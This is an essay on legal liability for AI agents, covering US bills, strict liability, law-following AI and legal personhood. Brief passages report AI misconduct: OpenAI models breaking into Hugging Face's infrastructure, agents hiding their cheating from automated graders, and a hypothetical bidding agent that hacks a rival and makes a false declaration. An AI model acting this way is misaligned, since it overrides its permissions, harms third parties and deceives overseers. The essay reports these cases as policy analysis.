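| SAFE AI Act | Developers | An unintended action by the model against a third party | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm caused by the model | Published for state legislatures, July 2026 |

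The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley (*To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*), would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. According to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake & Andersson, a victim could show that a reasonable alternative design was available, or that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A court could also infer a defect from the accident itself if such accidents ordinarily result from defects and other causes don't fully explain it.

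That last rule could help Teresa, because she wouldn't have to find the fault in the model's weights. But the developer would reply that every translator makes an occasional mistake, and that one wrong label in 50,000 is not a defect. The AI LEAD Act would make it easier to prove that a product is defective, but someone harmed by a good product's rare failure might still get no compensation.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking statute. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reported that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable for recklessness. In early October, Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers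 say*, wrote that the senators had introduced the bill, while LaCasse wrote that they had announced plans to do so.

This bill covers break-ins that nobody intended, but it does not impose strict liability. Its test for developers is close to ordinary negligence. That makes sense for a law with criminal penalties, since Murphy wants executives to risk prison, and imprisoning someone who had taken every reasonable precaution would be hard to defend. Even imprisoning people for a danger they should have noticed but didn't is unusual. Under this bill, the rival caterer could probably recover nothing from the catering company, which had no idea that its agent might hack anyone. It could recover from the developer if tests had shown such break-ins and the developer had done too little about them.

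Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act comes closest to the rule in the economic example. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The rival caterer is a third party because it never agreed to deal with the agent or its developer. Its claim would still depend in part on whether the final text counts a lost contract as harm.

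The SAFE AI Act mainly concerns safety. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Lack of intent protects a company under the hacking statute, but under this provision it would be part of the case against the company. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

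The Future of Life Institute's model bill is the purest example of strict liability, but it has the narrowest scope. It would apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only when one causes catastrophic harm. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. Victims would not have to prove a defect. If several frontier developers had contributed to the harm, a victim could recover full damages from any of them, and the developers would then divide the amount according to how much each had contributed.

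The Future of Life Institute bill also rules out the defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, or had "characteristics of intelligence, understanding, or intent". So the developer would have to pay even if premises 1 and 2 of the instruction argument were both false. Legislators can therefore write such a law without settling whether machines understand anything. But Teresa's overdose, the stolen bid and the Hugging Face break-in all fall far below the bill's thresholds. For smaller harms, the institute has a companion bill that treats frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else has substantially altered the model.

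### Objections

Scott and Ernst's worry about falling behind China is a version of the most common objection, that liability slows innovation. The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act reply, in a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, that their bill doesn't prescribe how companies develop AI and leaves them free to innovate. The economic example suggests a stronger reply, that strict liability stops a release only when the developer expects the release to do more damage than it is worth.

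That reply fails if a release benefits people who don't pay for it. Suppose the release worth $150,000 to the developer would also give the public $100,000 of free benefits, such as medical discoveries that anyone can use. Its total value would be $250,000, more than the $200,000 it costs society, but under strict liability the developer would still hold it back. Negligence gives the better result here, because the developer would release it. A government could keep strict liability and fix this problem by paying for the public benefit through grants or prizes. It seems fairer to fund valuable research from taxes than from the losses of the people an agent happens to harm.

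A second complaint is that developers would pay for what other people do with their models. If Owen, the pharmacist with a grudge, uses the agent to poison Teresa, making the developer pay seems unfair. The AI LEAD Act treats a deployer that intentionally misuses a system as if it were the developer. The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts deployers and end users from its strict liability but leaves negligence and other claims against them in place. Keeping deployers liable also matters for safety, because if the pharmacy chain never had to pay for overdoses, it would have less reason to keep the holds on dangerous drugs.

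The case for holding the developer liable is much stronger when the misuse is catastrophic. A terrorist who uses a model to design a biological weapon can't compensate thousands of families, and the developer may be the only company that could have stopped the model from helping. Even then, the developer doesn't deserve the same blame as the terrorist.

Open-weight models cause a more practical difficulty. Anyone can download their weights, run them on their own computer and remove their safeguards. After an accident, the operator may be anonymous and the developer may be a foreign company or a group of students with no money. 葉 also describes a letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban such models, partly because they help defenders.

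The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would require a foreign developer to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers before offering its system there. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would owe whatever the developer would have owed. A bakery that takes orders through a free foreign model might then have to pay for a defect it could neither find nor fix. It could try to recover the money from the developer, but would probably get little from a company with no assets. The rule would at least encourage businesses to choose developers who can pay. It wouldn't help when the deployer is unknown or has no money either.

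The Future of Life Institute would instead hold the original developer of an open-weight model strictly liable for five years after it releases the weights, including for models that others derive from them. The liability would cover only catastrophic harm that was reasonably foreseeable, so courts would again have to decide how broadly to describe what the developer should have foreseen, a question strict liability was supposed to avoid.

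Some harms are too large for any company or insurer to pay for. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers own an insurer together. Since each member's money would be at risk from the others' mistakes, the insurer could enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. American nuclear power has a similar arrangement. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators buy private insurance and contribute to a common fund after a serious accident, and the law caps their total liability.

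A common fund raises the limit on what developers can pay but doesn't remove it. If five developers could each contribute $20 billion, the fund would cover only a tenth of the losses from a $1 trillion disaster. Like the company with $2 million and a $10 million risk, the developers could pay for only part of the harm, and theirs would be a smaller part. This is a problem for the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which reserves strict liability for the harms that companies are least able to pay for. Damages for near misses would help, but for the worst risks it is safer to let a regulator stop a release in advance, as the SAFE AI Act would, than to rely on fear of a lawsuit.

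### Payment without blame

Even when strict liability works perfectly, it settles only who pays. Teresa would get her lost wages, but she wouldn't know whether anyone had wronged her. A developer that tested its agent for a year would owe her as much as one that ignored warnings from its own staff. That is right for compensation, since her injury is the same in both cases, but she could reasonably resent the second company and not the first.

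She might also learn less about what happened. In a negligence case, her lawyers would question the companies' engineers about what they tested and what they knew. Under strict liability she only needs to show that the agent caused her injury, so the companies don't have to disclose any of this. A company could pay her quickly and say nothing about how the wrong label got onto the pack. A law could require whoever pays to also explain what went wrong, for example by publishing an incident report.

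Companies may also treat damages as the price of doing harm. Suppose a developer learns that its agent will kill about one patient a year, that the courts will award the family $10 million, and that the agent earns $30 million. Strict liability gives the developer no financial reason to stop. If the deaths are the unavoidable cost of an agent that saves many more patients, releasing it may be defensible. If the developer could prevent them for $12 million but prefers to pay the $10 million, most people would think that its managers deserve punishment, and a court could decide whether they do only by examining what they knew and intended.

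## Holding the agent itself to account

When a court makes a company pay for what its agent did, the agent carries on as before unless someone changes it. Some philosophers and lawyers think the agent should carry part of the load itself. They have proposed three quite different arrangements:

| Proposal | What the agent would bear | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability without responsibility | Correction, isolation or deletion | Notice the harm and carry out the correction |
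| Law-following AI | Legal duties, but no rights | Build the agent to obey the law, and answer for it if it doesn't |
| Limited legal personhood | Claims against its own money | Register the agent and fund or insure it |

None of these requires the agent to deserve resentment, so even someone who is sure that machines feel nothing could accept them.

### Correcting an agent without blaming it

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) imagine two agents, H and W, that treat hospital patients. H kills a patient and W cures one. Both respond to what they observe, act without waiting for a prompt, and change their methods after seeing what worked. One is a human and the other is software, but nothing in this description shows which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that we have no good reason to call only one of them a moral agent.

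They use "moral agent" in an unusually broad sense. Anything counts if it can cause moral good or evil and has three features:

- interactivity, meaning that it changes its state in response to its surroundings;
- autonomy, meaning that it can also change its state without any outside stimulus;
- adaptability, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Such an agent is "accountable" for a harm simply because it is the source. To be responsible as well, it would need the right mental states. Oedipus is accountable for killing his father but not responsible, because he had tried to avoid it. A search-and-rescue dog is accountable for saving lives but not responsible, because for the dog it is a game. Accountability in this sense is much weaker than answerability, since nobody expects the dog to explain itself.

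According to Floridi and Sanders, people can deal with a harmful artificial agent by modifying it, cutting it off from the network or deleting it without a backup. Antivirus programs already do much the same to infected files.

Floridi and Sanders judge an agent by whether it stays within a limit that people set. An email filter might count as good if it misplaces no more than an agreed percentage of messages. By that standard, the pharmacy chain's agent could count as good even though it put Teresa in hospital, because it gets one Portuguese label in 50,000 wrong and the limit might be one in 10,000. Teresa could reasonably ask who chose that limit, and the answer would be a person or a company.

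The comparison with dogs also fails for correction. Training a dog that bites changes that one animal, but thousands of copies of an AI model may be running at once, all with the same weights. Deleting the copy that wrote Teresa's label would achieve nothing, because the next copy would make the same mistake. Retraining the model would help, but usually only the developer can do that. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI looked for ways to make its models less likely to attack infrastructure, which didn't require calling the models accountable.

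Floridi and Sanders see it as an advantage of their approach that we would be "less likely to assign responsibility at any cost". That could protect people such as the pharmacist with 48 seconds for each order. But Johnson objects that treating computers as independent agents draws attention away from people, and her objection applies here too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this approach leaves open who has to repair the agent, who should make amends, and who allowed it to operate under those conditions. Floridi and Sanders are right that we can correct an agent without finding a culprit, but we still need to look for one.

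### Legal duties without rights

The law currently imposes duties on people, and on companies and governments that act through people. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law also impose duties directly on AI agents. Developers would have to build agents that refuse to break important laws, such as core criminal laws, even when their users tell them to.

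Under this proposal, an agent would be a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have rights. The reverse is familiar in law; a baby, for example, has rights but no duties. The only clear precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention for completeness and reject as a model. They admit that once agents become important in society, people may be tempted to give them rights too.

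O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the objection that an agent is only a tool, and that we blame the stabber and not the knife. They argue that if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. This argument assumes that the knife can recognise a murder, though not that it can feel anything. The proposal therefore assumes that premise 2 is false in at least one sense. Language models can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability.

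One reason to impose the duty on AI agents, rather than simply on developers and operators, is that vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone else, and under current law an AI agent can't commit one. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who uses a team of AI agents instead of staff, gives them their first instructions and leaves them unsupervised. If these agents had legal duties of their own, a court could find that they had broken them and hold the founder liable.

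This would help the caterer whose rival's agent broke into its server. A court could find that the agent had violated a duty not to enter other people's systems, and make the company that used it pay. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest ways to settle what an agent knew or intended without deciding whether it has a mind. For instance, the law could treat an agent as knowing any information it received during a task. The bidding agent had read the caterer's prices, so it would count as having known that its declaration to the schools was false.

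O'Keefe and colleagues argue that people would still be responsible. Developers and users would have their own duty to ensure that their agents follow the law, and courts could fine them or make them pay damages if they didn't. In high-stakes settings, an organisation might have to show that its agent follows the law before using it. The case for requiring this is strongest in government, because legal immunities often protect the state and its officials from lawsuits.

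Such an agent is hard to build. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that the proposal treats AI systems too much like ordinary code, in which a programmer can make a forbidden act impossible. Developers can only train a model towards obeying the law, and it may learn something else. A model similar to the late o3 model that sided with its grader, for example, might obey the law only when it expected someone to check.

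Existing law may also be a poor guide for agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. One person who books tables at three restaurants and cancels two is a nuisance. If a million agents did this every evening, restaurants might go out of business even though no agent had broken a law.

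### An agent with a name and a bank account

A legal person, such as a company, can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Leibo and colleagues argue that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies put together for practical reasons, and that we can assign them separately. For example, an AI agent could be subject to sanctions without having a vote, and could make contracts without anyone deciding that it is conscious.

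Their main model is the ship. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of shell companies. Maritime law therefore lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear and pay, the court can have the ship or its cargo sold. This works because the ship is valuable, it has a name, and the authorities can stop it from leaving port, even though nobody thinks the ship did wrong.

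Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. If the agent were on a register, as companies are, the victim would have someone to sue, and a court could seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software.

This is an improvement when the agent has no owner, because the victim would otherwise get nothing, but it could make things worse when the agent has one. Suppose the catering company registers its bidding agent as a separate person and gives it $5,000. The agent breaks into the rival's server, and the rival loses a contract worth $200,000. If only the agent is liable, the rival can recover at most $5,000, and the company that profited from the break-in keeps the rest of its money. Mandatory insurance would help, but so would letting the rival also sue the company.

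A ship is also much easier to seize than an agent, which could have copies on servers in several countries and move its money in seconds. The register would work best for agents whose owners cooperate, though it is least needed for them.

Some American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies it to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids its government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, animals, plants or bodies of water. New Zealand, by contrast, made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Leibo and colleagues cite the river to show that personhood can also protect something a community values, without anyone claiming that it is conscious.

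The Idaho and Utah laws would block a registered agent that owns property and defends lawsuits, but they don't obviously block law-following AI, which would give agents duties without making them persons.

### Punishing something that cannot suffer

All three proposals face Sparrow's objection that we can't punish what can't suffer. John Danaher raised a related worry in his 2016 paper *Robots, law and the retribution gap*. When someone is seriously harmed, people want to punish whoever deserves it. Danaher argued that as robots cause more harm, people will keep looking for someone to punish, but the robots won't be appropriate targets and their makers often won't be culpable. He called this mismatch a "retribution gap".

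Deleting an agent wouldn't close that gap. It might comfort some victims, as putting down a dog may comfort the parents of a child it bit, but the agent would no more deserve to be deleted than the dog deserved to die. Fining a company is different because managers and shareholders feel the loss.

The usual reply is that punishment is also meant to deter and correct. Deterrence requires only that an agent change its behaviour when it expects a penalty, and correction requires only that people can change the agent.

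Suppose an agent's goal is to make as much money as possible, and a break-in would earn it $50,000. If it gets caught, a court will take $200,000 from its account. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is $20,000, so the break-in is worth it. The agent can make this calculation without feeling anything, and the penalty deters it only if the chance of getting caught is above 25%.

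The example also shows the limits of deterrence. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent like this an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever its user would gain and the risk is low enough. They prefer agents that treat the law as a reason in itself. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* also distinguishes accepting the law as a standard from merely avoiding its sanctions. An agent that accepted the law would leave the rival's server alone even if it had no chance of getting caught.

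Today's agents may well take a fine into account if their instructions mention it. But if a court then imposed the fine, the model's weights would stay the same, and the agent might start its next task with no record of it. The developer could make the penalty matter by training the model on it, but training can penalise only the misconduct that someone detects, so it may teach the model to hide its misconduct. OpenAI's agents had at times tried to conceal their cheating from automated graders.

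So deterrence and correction are possible without suffering, but people have to arrange them. The reply answers Sparrow well, but it is a poor reason to think that the agent has taken over any of the work of arranging them.

### A convenient culprit

A more serious objection is that holding the machine responsible lets people escape responsibility. Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS to compare people's claims with their employers' records. If the two conflicted, the system could send the claimant a questionnaire and, if no answer came within ten days, find the claimant guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. The penalties were up to four times the disputed benefits. The state reviewed about 22,000 of these automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong.

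MiDAS followed rules that people had written, so premise 1 is true of it. People decided that silence would count as evidence of fraud and that no caseworker needed to check. Switching MiDAS off was necessary, but it didn't identify these people. Making MiDAS a legal person would have been worse, because the victims might have had to sue a computer system with whatever money Michigan had given it. Instead, they sued the state, which agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million.

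A law-following agent in the same job might have noticed that a claimant had never opened the questionnaire, and refused to accuse her without evidence. But an agency that wanted quick findings of fraud might not have bought such an agent, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require that AI agents used in government be law-following.

An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, similarly complains that talk of "autonomous behavior" seems to explain a failure but doesn't identify anyone responsible. If an agent deletes a company's live systems, the article argues, it could do so only because of permissions a person had set. This is a good reason to ask about the permissions, but it doesn't follow that the deletion was that person's decision, any more than a bank robbery is the decision of whoever left the vault open.

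Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, thinks we should avoid the problem by not making agents of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she defines a moral agent as something that a society holds responsible for its actions. She accepts that people might be able to build machines with the necessary capacities, and that a society might find it convenient to hold them responsible. But we make both the machines and our ethical rules, so we have a choice, and she sees no coherent reason to create artificial agents that would compete with us for moral status.

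Leibo and colleagues cite Bryson to support their view that personhood is a choice rather than a fact to discover, but they disagree with her about what to choose. Her argument is persuasive for agents that a company sells, since the company can remain responsible for them. It is less helpful once someone has released an agent that has no owner, because it is then too late to choose not to make it.

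Pope Leo XIV raised the scapegoat objection on 30 October 2026, speaking to AI scientists at the Vatican. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* quotes him as saying that "machines are tools, not persons". He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave victims to confront "a faceless entity". AFP's *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026) reports that he called them tools because so-called artificial intelligence has no body, feels neither joy nor pain, and does not learn through relationships what love, work or responsibility mean. AFP also reports that he wants developers of AI agents to bear clear responsibility for what the agents do.

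The Pope's account of what machines lack is close to Véliz's. Even if it is right, it doesn't rule out legal personhood for agents, because companies are legal persons and don't feel joy or pain either. Companies are also rather faceless, yet victims often prefer to sue them because they have more money than their employees. Legal personhood for agents becomes a problem if it shields the people responsible instead of making the agent liable alongside them. The Pope's warning applies to any scheme that would let a company answer a complaint by blaming its agent, as Air Canada tried to do. California's Assembly Bill 316 bars a version of that defence in court, but the public may still believe it.

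### Does blaming the machine excuse people?

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Minjoo Joo (2024) gave participants cases based on real incidents, such as an AI system that put racist labels on photographs. Some versions gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby to make it seem more like a person. Participants who thought the AI had a more humanlike mind blamed it more.

The effect on the company's blame depended on how Joo asked the question. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI gave the company a smaller share when they had to divide the blame between the parties, but blamed it no less when they rated each party separately. So people don't necessarily think better of a company because they also blame its machine, but they do take blame away from the company when they have to treat blame as a fixed sum, which is the mistake in premise 4.

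In many American states, juries in negligence cases divide fault into percentages that add up to 100, and in some of those states each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose a patient loses $100,000, and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to a company and 40% to its AI agent. The patient would get $60,000 from the company, but could collect the other $40,000 only to the extent that the agent had money. If an agent can be a defendant, the law should therefore make its operator or developer liable for the agent's share too.

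But treating the system as a mere tool doesn't solve the problem. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2023), by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies about sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. This was apparently because they thought the algorithm was less likely to be prejudiced. So a company may benefit from using a machine whether or not people see a mind in it.

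In both papers, people answered questions about short written cases, and neither paper covered agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Jurors who hear evidence for a week might judge differently.

### What would favour each proposal

The case for correcting agents directly would be stronger if corrections lasted. After a developer retrains a model that broke into one company's server, testers could check whether it stays out of other systems on tasks unlike the one where it went wrong. They should also check what the developer changed in its own procedures. If developers that announce a corrected model tend to leave their monitoring and permissions unchanged, Johnson's objection is right in practice.

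The best evidence for law-following AI would come from pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the profitable option is legal. An agent should take the option when it is legal and refuse when it isn't, just as reliably when it has good reason to think nobody is watching. Testers would also need to count the lawful requests it refuses. Pattison and colleagues found that models mostly wouldn't help people get around unjust or absurd rules, so training an agent to take the law more seriously might also make it less helpful to people with a legitimate complaint.

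The argument for legal personhood depends on how many harmful agents have money but no owner anyone can find. In the best-known cases so far, the victims knew whom to approach. Hugging Face soon learned that the intruders were OpenAI's models, Jake Moffatt knew which airline's website he had used, and the people MiDAS accused knew the accusation came from Michigan. As long as that remains typical, registering an agent and giving it its own bank account would mostly protect its owner from liability.
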